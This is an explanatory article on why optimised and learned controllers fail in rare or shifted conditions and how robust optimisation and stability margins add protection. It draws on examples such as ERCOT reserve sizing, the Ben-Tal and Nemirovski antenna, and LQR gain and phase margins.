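# Why optimised and learned controllers fail in rare conditions, and how to build in margin

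## What an optimised controller is and how data shape it

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions. A thermostat is one: it reads a temperature and switches a heater on or off. Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a warehouse or a power grid. For a simple plant somebody can write the rule by hand. For a complicated one, engineers more often write down a number they want to keep small, such as fuel burnt or minutes of delay, and have a computer find the rule that does best by that number. The product is an optimised controller. When machine learning fits the rule, from an expert's examples, from logged data or by trial and error, the product is a learned policy. ("Policy" and "controller" mean the same thing. Machine learning prefers the first word and engineering the second.)

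Either way, the computer needs a description of the conditions the plant will meet, and most of that description comes from the past. A controller can therefore run well for years and then fail on a day when conditions differ from that past. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers have both studied this problem, mostly separately, though they share a formulation of it. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018), a survey meant to get the two groups talking, calls them "practically disjoint".

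### The control problem

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment. For a grid it might hold the output of every power station and the charge in every battery. The action u is whatever the controller can set. The disturbance w is an outside influence that the controller does not choose, such as weather, demand or sensor noise. Time runs in steps, and a function f, the dynamics, gives the next state:

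xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

A cost c(x, u) puts a price on each step. A constraint g(x, u) ≤ 0 marks a limit, for instance the current that a power line can carry before it overheats. The policy π turns the state into an action. The design problem is then:

choose π to minimise E[c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_N, u_N)]

subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), uₜ = π(xₜ) and g(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0

E is the expected value, the average over all disturbances weighted by their probability. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) set up the problem in roughly this way in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, and note that engineers may only partly know the dynamics, the cost and the constraints. Recht maximises a reward instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

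Because the total is an expected value, an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand adds a thousandth of its cost to it. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no policy can satisfy the constraint every time, so the designer has to choose whether the constraint must hold for every disturbance in a stated set, must hold with a stated probability, or can be violated at a penalty each time.

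### Four kinds of controller

A linear programme minimises a cost that is a weighted sum of the decisions, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of those decisions. Grid operators use such programmes to schedule power plants. Suppose demand is 900 MW, and three plants offer 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, 400 MW at $35 and 300 MW at $90. The cheapest schedule runs the first plant at full capacity, takes 300 MW from the second and leaves the third idle, for $22,500 an hour. The Texas grid operator repeats its dispatch calculation every five minutes.

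The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, suits plants that need continual small corrections, such as a camera drone holding its position in a breeze. The dynamics are linear, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, and the cost is quadratic, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q prices deviation from the target and R prices effort. Over a long horizon the best policy is simply u = −Kx, with a fixed matrix K:

K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA, where M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

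LQR needs the full state. If the drone has only noisy sensors, engineers first estimate the state from them and apply the same K to the estimate, which makes the controller linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG. (How much modelling error the two tolerate is another matter, and for LQG it can be almost none.)

Model predictive control (MPC) replans as it runs. To heat an office building, a program uses the weather forecast to plan the next day of heating, applies the first 15 minutes of the plan, measures the temperature and plans again. MPC can directly include limits on temperatures and boiler output. Recht points out that repeated measuring and replanning corrects for many errors in the model, so MPC is less fragile than theory suggests.

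Learned policies are often neural networks. In reinforcement learning (RL), a traffic-light policy might train on thousands of simulated rush hours, with a reward for short queues. In imitation learning, engineers record what an expert did in each state and fit the network to reproduce it. The expert can be a person, or an MPC that takes too long to run live. Schoellig and colleagues observe that RL without a model needs very little prior knowledge but a lot of data, and does not guarantee safety by itself.

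### Where past data enter

Data shape the controller most obviously through the model of the plant. Engineers apply varied inputs, record the response and fit A and B, or a neural network, to it. They then often design the controller as if the fitted model were correct, which Recht calls nominal control. Recht's test case is an idealised data centre with three heat sources. Without cooling, each source's temperature deviation grows by 1% per step, and a little heat leaks between neighbours. The designer penalises cooling power heavily, with R a thousand times Q. If the fitted growth factor for a source is below 1, that source cools down by itself in the model, so the optimised controller uses less power to cool it.

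For a single source with a true factor of 1.01, the LQR formula gives K = 0.042, and the deviation shrinks to 0.968 of its size at each step. If the factor is estimated as 0.95, the formula gives K = 0.0089. The real source's deviation then grows by a factor of 1.01 − 0.0089 = 1.0011 at every step, and the source heats up without limit. The deviation takes about 620 steps to double, so a 50-step test would show a rise of only 6%. In Recht's simulations of the three-source system, nominal control frequently produced controllers that failed to stabilise it. Recht also acknowledges that the method seems to work quite well in industrial practice, and considers it an open problem to determine when it should.

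Data also shape a controller through forecasts and scenarios. Grid operators pay for reserve power, which is capacity kept ready in case demand exceeds the forecast or a plant breaks down. *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement* (Mago, 2025) describes how the Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), would size two of its reserves for 2026. The inputs are forecast errors, breakdowns that accumulate over six hours, and a partial credit for spare capacity that past records show was available anyway. A simulation draws from these and raises the reserve until the chance of running below a safety threshold falls to one in ten years. The resulting policy is a table that sets a minimum for each hour of the day in each month. Because the minimum depends only on month and hour, it is the same for a freezing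 January morning as for a mild one, although staff can buy more when they see trouble coming.

In July 2026, ERCOT disclosed in *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* that mistakes in processing the forecast errors, along with faults in the optimisation, had made the model understate uncertainty. With the corrected model, the two reserves together would have been about 3,700 MW larger in the average hour. ERCOT had seen no reliability problems as a result. Uncertainty sometimes exceeded what the posted reserves covered, but spare capacity, some of it from new batteries, filled the gap. Seven months without a reliability problem is weak evidence that the smaller reserve was enough. Even if the error had raised the rate of breaches tenfold, from one in ten years to one a year, a seven-month period would still be more likely than not to pass without a breach.

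The designer chooses the cost function, and data influence it less visibly. Engineers adjust its weights until trial runs look right, so the weights depend on the conditions of those trials. Schoellig and colleagues describe an automatic tuner that finds a near-optimal setting for a pole-balancing controller after five iterations, scoring each setting on 30 seconds of operation. This is very little testing, but each score reflects only the disturbances that occurred in those 30 seconds. For a learned policy, the training episodes serve as the model, the forecast and the trials at once.

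People can also agree on the data but disagree about the objective. In comments filed with Mago's presentation, the independent monitor of the Texas market objected that about 2 GW of the proposed 5.1 GW of reserve added no reliability. The monitor accepted the type of model but disputed its settings: how many hours ahead to look, how long a battery must be able to discharge, and whether failure means an official alert about low reserves or the disconnection of customers. With the monitor's settings, 2.1 GW would be enough.

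### Margin, and what people mean by "unusual"

Margin is how much conditions can worsen before the system breaks a limit or becomes unstable. Grid planners measure one kind of margin as capacity beyond expected peak demand. For the winter of 2025–26, S&P Global reported a margin of 36% for ERCOT over an expected peak of 68.1 GW, or about 24.5 GW. The same report gave a 1.8% probability of deliberate power cuts. Both figures can be right because the 36% refers to normal conditions, while severe cold raises demand and disables plants at the same time.

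A designer can also put margin inside the controller. In a simulation by Schoellig and colleagues, an MPC drives a car over partly unmapped terrain and keeps the predicted speed plus β standard deviations of the prediction error below a speed limit. The car broke the limit with β = 0 but not with β = 2, which raised the control cost. The standard deviation comes from the learned model, so an overconfident model would shrink the margin. In a companion example, wrong assumptions about the shape of the terrain made the model overconfident.

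How much a margin helps depends on the kind of unusual day. A hypothetical grid holds 4.5 GW of reserve on cold mornings. Its shortfall is the demand above forecast plus any loss of supply that the schedule did not allow for. This shortfall follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 GW.

A shortfall above 4.5 GW can be a rare draw from an unchanged distribution. The reserve is three standard deviations, so a shortfall exceeds it in about one cold-morning hour in 740. The operator can accept this risk or pay for more reserve, and 6 GW would reduce the risk to about one hour in 32,000. The hard part is estimating the tail, the extreme and improbable end of the distribution, well enough to choose.

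Or the distribution may have changed. Suppose many homes have switched from gas to electric heating, and the forecast, fitted to earlier winters, now underestimates demand by 1 GW on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 GW. The same reserve now falls short in one hour in 39. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that conditions occur with different probabilities in use than in the design data. A longer record of old winters would not help, because it would only describe the old distribution more precisely. The operator needs recent data, or a reserve that is adequate under a range of plausible distributions.

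Real grids are moving in this direction. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) put peak demand for winter 2025–26 at 20 GW above the previous winter's, Utility Dive reported. NERC expects the reserve margin in PJM, the largest regional grid, to fall from nearly 30% to about 14% in 2030, according to The Spokesman-Review, which also reported that electric heating is making winter peaks grow faster than summer ones. For the winter of 2026–27, federal regulators found more generation than a year earlier but, because of data centres, a smaller margin for error in extreme cold, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026). Planners can foresee these changes, but a controller fitted to earlier winters cannot adjust to them until somebody refits it.

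The third possibility is an event that the model cannot represent. Suppose the invented grid has 20 gas plants of 600 MW, each with a 5% chance of breaking down. If the model treats breakdowns as independent, it puts the chance of losing ten or more at once at about one in 90 million. But if ten of the plants draw on one pipeline that freezes on one very cold day in a hundred, the true chance on a very cold day is at least 1%, and a freeze removes 6 GW at once. Extra reserve may be worthless if it comes from plants on the same pipeline. The remedy is to include the pipeline in the model, or to change the grid itself by insulating equipment or building lines to other regions.

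Walton (2026) reported in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that NERC sees this sort of danger in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England, where pipeline and transmission constraints could cause shortages in extreme weather. Some evidence suggests that physical remedies work. Howland (2026) reported in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* that federal regulators and NERC credited better preparation and power transfers between regions with helping to avoid planned blackouts in the bitter cold of early 2026. Storms differ, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

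Which category a freeze falls into depends on the model as much as on the weather. Once the planner has added the pipeline to the model, the next freeze is only a rare draw.

### Does tuning for the expected case hurt in the rare one?

Sometimes the expected strength of disturbances has no effect on the optimal controller. In *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, Tedrake (2024) works through LQR with random disturbances that average zero and are independent from one step to the next. These disturbances add a constant to the expected cost but leave the gain K unchanged, so a designer who expects gusts twice as strong gets the same controller. Real gusts last longer than one time step, which violates the independence assumption, so Tedrake adds a model of the wind to the plant before computing K for a drone.

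According to Tedrake, critics of minimising an expected value usually object that it gives no guarantees about performance. The alternative is to design for the worst disturbance in a stated set. This requires less knowledge, since it is easier to promise that a drone will survive gusts below 35 mph than to give the probability of every gust, but critics usually object that it is too cautious.

Suppose a lean schedule costs 100 on an ordinary day and 5,000 on a severe one, while a cautious schedule costs 103 and 1,000. If one day in 1,000 is severe, the expected costs are 104.9 for the lean schedule and 103.9 for the cautious one, so minimising expected cost selects the cautious schedule. It selects the lean schedule if severe days are rarer than about one in 1,330, or if the data contain no severe days, whatever their true frequency.

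An optimisation can sacrifice performance on a rare, severe day for two reasons. It may use the right probability for that day, but the savings on ordinary days are worth more on average. An objection to that result is an objection to the cost function. Or the sacrifice may be a mistake, because the data or the model gave the severe day too little weight. The central question about optimised and learned controllers is when tuning for the expected case reduces performance in rare cases and when it does not, as with LQR in steady noise or the cautious schedule at one in 1,000.

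## Why optimal plans sit close to their limits and what a margin costs

In the three-plant example, the cheapest schedule ran the first plant at its full 600 MW capacity and generated exactly the 900 MW that customers wanted. Engineers call a constraint binding when it holds with nothing to spare, and the best solution of a linear programme normally has several. A binding constraint has no margin, so a small error in the data is enough to break it, even in ordinary conditions.

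### Why the optimum lies at a corner

Suppose a warehouse handles x heavy orders and y fragile orders per shift. A heavy order earns $3 and takes two minutes of the crane and one minute at the packing station. A fragile order earns $2 and takes one minute of the crane and three of packing. The crane has 400 minutes per shift and the packing station 600:

maximise 3x + 2y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 400, x + 3y ≤ 600, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

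If the crane and the packing station both have time left, the warehouse can take another order and earn more, so the best plan must fill at least one of them. If only the crane is full, replacing one heavy order with two fragile ones uses the same crane time and earns $1 more. The warehouse can keep making this swap until the packing station is full too. The best plan is therefore at the corner where both are full, with 120 heavy orders, 160 fragile ones and a profit of $680.

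If a heavy order really takes 2.02 minutes of crane time, the plan needs 402.4 minutes and the crane has 400. When errors in the timings are as likely to be positive as negative, each constraint fails on half of all shifts. If the errors in the two constraints are independent, at least one fails on three shifts in four. (A curved cost can have its minimum inside the permitted region, as in an LQR problem whose limits are far away. A linear cost cannot, unless it is constant.)

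Still, running 2.4 minutes over on a crane is only a nuisance. Binding constraints explain why small errors break plans, but a small error usually breaks a plan badly only when large quantities nearly cancel. Suppose pumps send 10,000 cubic metres of water an hour into a tank, customers draw 9,990, and the tank has room for a net gain of 10. If the true inflow is 0.1% higher, the net gain is 20, double the limit.

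### An antenna that works only on paper

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, show how bad this can get. Their antenna has 40 concentric rings, with radii from 0.1 to 4 wavelengths. The designer chooses a weight xⱼ for each ring, which sets how strongly to amplify its signal. The antenna's response in a direction θ degrees above the plane of the rings is the weighted sum of the responses of the rings:

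D(θ) = x₁D₁(θ) + x₂D₂(θ) + … + x₄₀D₄₀(θ)

The antenna's response must stay between 0.9 and 1 from 77 to 90 degrees, which is nearly straight up. Between 0 and 70 degrees the antenna should pick up as little as possible, so the designer minimises the largest response in that range, called the sidelobe level. With the first requirement as a constraint, this is a linear programme, and its solution has a sidelobe level of 0.018.

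No amplifier has exactly the gain its designer specified. In each of 100 trials, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski multiplied every weight by an independent random factor within 0.1% of one. The sidelobe level ranged from 97 to 536. In the band where the response should have been between 0.9 and 1, it missed by as much as 1,338.

Errors of at most 0.1% can shift a sum by 536 only if the absolute values of its terms add up to at least 536,000. The "optimal" antenna therefore has large positive and negative contributions that cancel to 0.018, and the linear programme had no penalty or constraint to keep them small.

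Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then redesigned the antenna in two ways, both requiring the constraints to hold despite errors of 0.1%. The nominal design is the original one, which was computed as if the data were exact. The ranges come from 100 random trials.

| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
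| Robust, interval set | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Both robust designs also tolerated errors 20 times larger than they were meant for, except that the ellipsoidal one then missed the 0.9-to-1 band by up to 0.009. On paper, the margin made the sidelobe level 3.6 times worse than the 0.018 achieved without it, but real amplifiers could not have reached 0.018.

### How common is this?

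The antenna could be an unusual case, but an earlier study tested a wider set of problems. For *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) took 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test solvers. They assumed that simple fractions, and all coefficients in equality constraints, were exact. They treated awkward numbers such as −8.598819 as measurements and changed each at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solver's optimum then broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's right-hand side.

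*Robust Optimization*, a textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, reports violations of over 100% in six of the 13 problems. The worst was 210,000%, in PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables. The textbook prints another of PILOT4's constraints in full, so readers can check the cause. The right-hand side is 23.4. At the optimum, one term contributes +104,958 and seven others together contribute −104,935, so the constraint binds. If each of the seven coefficients is off by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the left-hand side falls by about 105, or 450% of the right-hand side. (The 2002 paper gives the error in this example as 0.01%, but the arithmetic only works with 0.1%.) Random errors of up to 0.1% broke the constraint in half of the trials, and in 18% of trials they broke it by more than 150%.

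Expressing a shortfall as a percentage of the constraint's right-hand side can exaggerate the harm. A shortfall of 105 is 450% of 23.4, but only 0.1% of the quantities that flow in and out. It may be a disaster if the constraint keeps a tank from running dry, but perhaps nobody would notice if somebody could top up the balance from elsewhere. Also, 77 of the 90 problems did not fail by this test. The study establishes that ordinary-looking linear programmes can be extremely fragile, but it gives only a rough idea of how many are, because a collection of test problems is not a random sample of plans in use.

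Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed solutions that withstand errors of 0.1%, ten times the errors in the test. More surprisingly, these solutions never lost more than 1% of the objective. This is probably because many different plans have almost the same objective value as the best one. The solver returns one of the best without considering how sensitive it is to errors.

### Writing the errors into the problem

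To get a robust solution, the designer first states which errors the plan must withstand. These form the uncertainty set U. The designer then requires each constraint to hold for every possibility in the set:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b for every (a₁, …, aₙ) in U

The resulting problem is called the robust counterpart of the original. If the objective is uncertain too, the designer minimises its worst value over U. Each original constraint becomes infinitely many, one for every possible set of coefficients, but for simple uncertainty sets the designer can work out the worst coefficients by hand and keep only that case.

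Take the interval set, in which each coefficient aⱼ lies within δⱼ of its nominal value āⱼ. The worst case for a positive xⱼ is āⱼ + δⱼ, and for a negative xⱼ it is āⱼ − δⱼ. Either way the left-hand side rises by δⱼ|xⱼ|, so the constraint becomes:

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + (δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ|) ≤ b

The sum in brackets is the margin. It grows with the size of the decisions, which is why the robust antenna's weights are not enormous. The problem is still a linear programme, because a new variable yⱼ, with −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, can replace each |xⱼ|. Soyster considered this version in 1973. If all four timings in the warehouse can be off by 1%, the robust plan has about 119 heavy orders and 158 fragile ones, before rounding, and earns $673 instead of $680.

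The interval set guards against every error taking its most harmful value at once. That hardly ever happens if the errors are random and independent. If aⱼ has standard deviation σⱼ, the whole left-hand side has standard deviation √(σ₁²x₁² + … + σₙ²xₙ²), and the designer can ask for a margin of Ω standard deviations:

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + Ω√(σ₁²x₁² + … + σₙ²xₙ²) ≤ b

This is the robust counterpart for an ellipsoidal uncertainty set. In this set, each coefficient is aⱼ = āⱼ + σⱼzⱼ, where z can be any vector of length at most Ω. The errors add σ₁x₁z₁ + … + σₙxₙzₙ to the left-hand side. This sum is largest when z has length Ω and points in the same direction as (σ₁x₁, …, σₙxₙ). It then equals Ω times the length of that vector, which is the square-root term above.

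Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), or about one in a million for Ω = 5.24. The ellipsoidal margin gets smaller relative to the interval margin as the number of terms increases. With 10,000 terms that can each be off by one unit, the interval margin is 10,000 units, while the ellipsoidal margin is at most 5.24 × √10,000 = 524 units.

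### A budget for errors

With the square root, the problem is no longer a linear program. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) proposed a method that keeps it linear and lets the designer adjust how cautious to be. The designer chooses a number Γ, called the budget of uncertainty. The constraint must then hold when any Γ of the coefficients take their worst values and the others stay nominal, so the margin is the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|. Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal plan, and Γ = n gives the interval plan.

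In practice all n coefficients will be a little wrong, not just Γ of them. But independent errors partly cancel, so the plan usually survives anyway. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of a violation is at most roughly

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. To keep the chance below 1%, (Γ − 1)/√n must be at least 2.33. With 200 uncertain coefficients, √n is 14.1 and Γ comes to about 34.

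Coin tosses illustrate this result. Symmetric errors are hardest to withstand when each one is always at its full size and equally likely to harm or help. If the 200 terms are equally large, it takes 117 harmful errors and 83 helpful ones to use up a budget of 34. A fair coin gives 117 or more heads in 200 tosses just under 1% of the time.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) show how much value this protection gives up in one example. The task is to choose from 200 items of uncertain weight and pack the most value under a weight limit. The nominal solution has a value of 5,592 and up to a 50% chance of breaking the limit. A budget of 36.8 lowers the value by 1.5%, to 5,506, and cuts the chance of violation to at most 0.6%. Protection against all 200 errors lowers the value by 5.5%, to 5,283. In this problem, the budget of 36.8 therefore removes nearly all of the risk for just over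 a quarter of the value lost under full protection, provided that the errors are independent.

### When the errors move together

Suppose a delivery company runs 200 routes a day that take five hours each, and any route may take up to half an hour more or less. On average the company needs 1,000 driver-hours a day. A budget of 34 allows for 34 routes running the full half hour over, which adds 34 × 0.5 = 17 hours, so the company schedules 1,017. Full protection, which allows for all 200 routes running half an hour over, would require 1,100.

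A storm then slows every route by 12 minutes. This is well within the half hour that the planner allowed for each route, but it adds 40 hours to the total, more than twice the margin. The margin covers only about five minutes per route when every route is delayed together. If such a storm comes on one day in 20, the company runs short of drivers about that often, well above the bound of one day in 100.

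Shared errors can do damage even when no single event is behind them. If n errors each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is:

σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If each route is equally likely to run half an hour over or under plan, the standard deviation of the total error is 7.1 hours when the routes are independent and 23.4 hours when the correlation between them is 0.05. If the total error follows a bell curve, its chance of exceeding the 17-hour margin is about 23% at a correlation of 0.05 and 8% at a correlation of 0.01. A year of daily records for any one pair of routes could not distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero. The company would do better to look at the daily totals, whose standard deviation would be about three times what independence implies.

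Aware of this danger, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend the ellipsoidal set only when there are strong reasons to believe the errors are random with a known, light-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are extremely unlikely. An ellipsoid can also represent correlated errors if the designer replaces the sum under the square root with xᵀVx, where V holds the variances and covariances. But someone has to estimate V, and if the records come from a calm year, the estimated covariances will be too small, which makes the margin too small.

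A more direct remedy, as with the frozen pipeline, is to include the storm in the model, as part of the uncertainty set. The time for route j becomes its usual time, plus the storm's effect on it, plus an error of its own. The company then needs 40 hours for the storm and 17 for the individual errors, or 57 in total, compared with 100 for full protection. This only works if the planner has thought of the shock and knows roughly how each route responds to it. The Texas freeze of February 2021 was a shared shock like the storm, since cold disabled many power plants at once.

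Ben-Tal and colleagues object more broadly to probabilistic guarantees. Estimating a distribution in many dimensions can take an unrealistic number of observations, and a designer who guarantees results for a range of distributions (an ambiguity set) is already partly designing for the worst case. Even a correct probability may be of little use to someone who faces the risk only once. The delivery company plans every day and can tolerate one bad day in 100, but a saver goes through retirement once and has no second attempt if a pension fund with a 99% probability of success fails.

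An ordinary robust solution guarantees nothing when the data fall outside the uncertainty set. For constraints that can tolerate some violation, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, describe a version that keeps the guarantee inside the set and also limits the violation outside it. The violation can be at most α times the data's distance from the set, and the designer chooses α. This seems sensible for a controller, because the guarantee weakens gradually as the data move away from the set instead of disappearing at its edge.

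### Firebreaks where the sparks usually fall

The delivery company used its margin to guard against the errors it saw every day. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that this is typical of optimised systems, which withstand the disturbances they were designed for but become extremely sensitive to design flaws and unplanned disturbances. They illustrate this with a forest on a 32 × 32 grid, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on a random cell, with some cells more likely to be hit than others. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

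If someone plants the trees at random, the yield rises with density until most of the trees join into one huge cluster, and then the yield collapses. A designer who knows where sparks tend to fall can plant far more densely, leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. One of Carlson and Doyle's algorithms adds trees one at a time, each in the cell that gives the highest expected yield, and reaches yields above 0.9.

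Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model, which shows where the firebreaks go. Suppose a region has spark probability p per unit of land, and firebreaks divide it into patches of area s. A spark burns a whole patch, so the expected loss per unit of land is ps. The firebreaks take up k/√s per unit of land, since small patches have more edge for their area. The sum ps + k/√s is smallest when

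s = (k/2p)^(2/3)

So where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are 100 times larger. Say a busy region has p = 1 and s = 1, and a quiet one has p = 0.001 and s = 100. Their expected fire losses per unit of land are 1 and 0.1, so the quiet region looks safer. If a new road then brings as many sparks to the quiet region as to the busy one, the quiet region's expected loss rises from 0.1 to 100. With firebreaks planned for the new spark pattern, it would be 1.

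Carlson and Doyle found the same weakness on their grid. When they spread sparks evenly over a forest optimised for a different pattern of sparks, large fires became more frequent than small ones. A single tree in a firebreak was also enough to let a fire through. Small changes don't have these effects on a randomly planted forest, but its yield is much lower.

Critics have mostly attacked a different part of the theory, its explanation of power laws. Carlson and Doyle showed that fire sizes in an optimised forest follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of fires above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. They proposed that optimisation could explain power laws in many complex systems. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they had to assume three other power laws to get this one. Newman and colleagues calculated that in the two-dimensional model, fires at least ten times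 as large should be about 32 times as rare, but the measurements they cite for real forests imply that such fires are about three times as rare.

Real fires may not follow a power law. *Seeing through noise in power laws* examined 203,784 fires in the United States and found that only the largest 0.3% were consistent with one. In *Spatiotemporal prediction of wildfire size extremes with Bayesian finite sample maxima*, a lognormal distribution predicted burned areas best, and a heavier-tailed alternative predicted fires far larger than any in the data. But *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* cites earlier work in which a power law fitted well. Carlson and Doyle wrote that the model was "at best remotely connected with forest management" and called the power law the least important of its features.

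The criticism by Newman and colleagues matters more for controller design. They point out that Carlson and Doyle's designer cares only about the average yield. When they gave the designer a utility function that penalises large losses more than proportionally, the largest fires became much rarer. The average yield on a 128 × 128 grid fell only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with strong risk aversion. They warn that caution could reduce yield more in other models. They also conjecture that the cautious forest would cope better with faulty firebreaks and changed sparks, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this.

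The reasoning behind the forest's patch sizes applies whenever protection is costly and a designer minimises the expected loss. Rare shocks then get less protection than common ones. But none of this shows that power grids or airlines behave like the forest. A real system also has many owners, and *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the single designer with self-interested players who decide independently. A landowner who pays for a firebreak also protects the neighbours, so one would expect too few firebreaks at the boundaries.

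According to *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* (Doyle and Csete, 2011), engineers built the internet's core protocols mainly to survive physical attacks on the hardware of small networks whose users trusted one another. Today the hardware is reliable but the users are not trustworthy, and the protocols have lasting security problems.

### When a margin is nearly free

For a linear programme, the cost of a small margin is easy to compute from the shadow prices of the binding constraints. A constraint's shadow price is the extra profit from relaxing it by one unit. In the warehouse, an extra minute of crane time is worth $1.40 and an extra minute of packing $0.20. Keeping 20 minutes of crane time in reserve therefore costs $28 a shift, or 4% of profit, while reserving 20 minutes of packing costs $4, or 0.6%. If a constraint does not bind, a margin costs nothing until it exceeds the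 slack.

A margin also sacrifices little performance when the optimum is flat, meaning that quite different designs perform almost equally well. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a truss, a frame of thin bars, to bend as little as possible under one particular load. A different load, only 1% as strong, made it bend 17 times as much as the main load did. They then designed a second truss that also had to withstand small loads in any direction, up to 10% of the main one. It weighed the same and bent only 0.2% more under the main load. In the worst case, it bent 1.003 times as much as the original truss did under the main load, while the original bent more than 3,360 times as much.

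Smooth cost functions have a similar advantage, since a small step away from the minimum changes the cost very little. In the busy region of the forest, making the patches 20% smaller than the optimum raises the total cost by 1.2%. The increase grows quickly after that, and halving the patch size raises the total cost by 11%.

Adding margin means giving up a lot when good performance depended on cancellation, as it did in the antenna, or when a shock affects everything at once. It is also expensive when the reserve sits idle on every ordinary day. If the delivery company pays drivers $30 an hour, keeping 40 extra driver-hours for storms costs $1,200 a day. If a storm comes one day in 20, the reserve is worthwhile only if running short on a storm day would cost more than $24,000.

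However, the company may not have to decide so far ahead. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski separate decisions that a planner must make now from those that can wait until some of the data are known. The best rule for the later decisions is usually far too hard to compute, so they consider only linear rules, and they report that in inventory management this can make robust plans dramatically less conservative. The delivery company, for example, could call in 200 extra driver-hours for each hour of delay per route that the forecast predicts. Even at $60 an hour, calling in 40 hours on one day in 20 costs an average of $120 a day instead of $1,200. If half of the storm warnings are false alarms, the average rises to $240, which is still a fifth of $1,200. These savings depend on the warning coming before the vans leave and on the drivers being able to get to work in the storm.

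## Optimal feedback controllers with almost no stability margin

Nobody corrects an antenna's weights or a day's delivery plan while it is in use, so small errors have their full effect. Feedback cancels many such errors, but it can also make a system unstable. If the corrections are too strong or come too late, each one can overshoot by more than the last. An optimised feedback controller can be extremely close to instability while its expected performance looks excellent.

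### Gain margin and phase margin

Suppose a shower is 4 degrees too cold. The person in it turns the tap by an amount they expect to halve the error, waits for the water to respond and repeats. If the tap is three times as strong as expected, the water ends up 2 degrees too hot, then 1 degree too cold, and eventually settles at the right temperature. If the tap is more than four times as strong, each correction leaves a larger error than the one before. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response can differ from the expected one before the loop becomes unstable. Here the upper limit is 4. An unstable plant, such as a rocket balancing on its own thrust, also has a lower limit, because corrections that are too weak let it fall over.

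The phase margin is the extra delay a feedback loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Engineers treat a disturbance as a sum of waves and express delay in degrees of a wave's cycle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. For a wave that repeats every 6 seconds, a lag of 60 degrees is a delay of one second. Engineers measure the phase margin at the frequency where a wave returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. Aircraft specifications commonly require a phase margin of 45 degrees, and stability at anything from half to double the expected gain.

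### What LQR guarantees

LQR does better than that in continuous time. Let L(jω) be a complex number that gives the size and phase of a wave of frequency ω after one trip around the loop:

L(jω) = K(jωI − A)⁻¹B

Feedback subtracts what comes back, so if L = −1 at some frequency, the wave sustains itself and the loop is on the edge of instability. Rudolf Kalman proved that an LQR controller with one input satisfies

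|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

so L always stays at least a distance of 1 from the point −1. If the plant's gain is m times the expected one, the loop reaches the edge when L = −1/m. For every m above one half, that point lies less than 1 away from −1, where L cannot go. Extra lag rotates L without changing its size, so it can only produce −1 at a frequency where |L| = 1. Any such L that respects Kalman's inequality is at least 60 degrees away from −1. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, accordingly list a 60-degree phase margin, no upper limit on gain and tolerance of a 50% reduction.

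According to MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), the guarantee holds if Q and R have only positive eigenvalues, the cost contains no products of states and actions, and the controller measures the full state. With several inputs, the margins apply to each input separately if R is diagonal.

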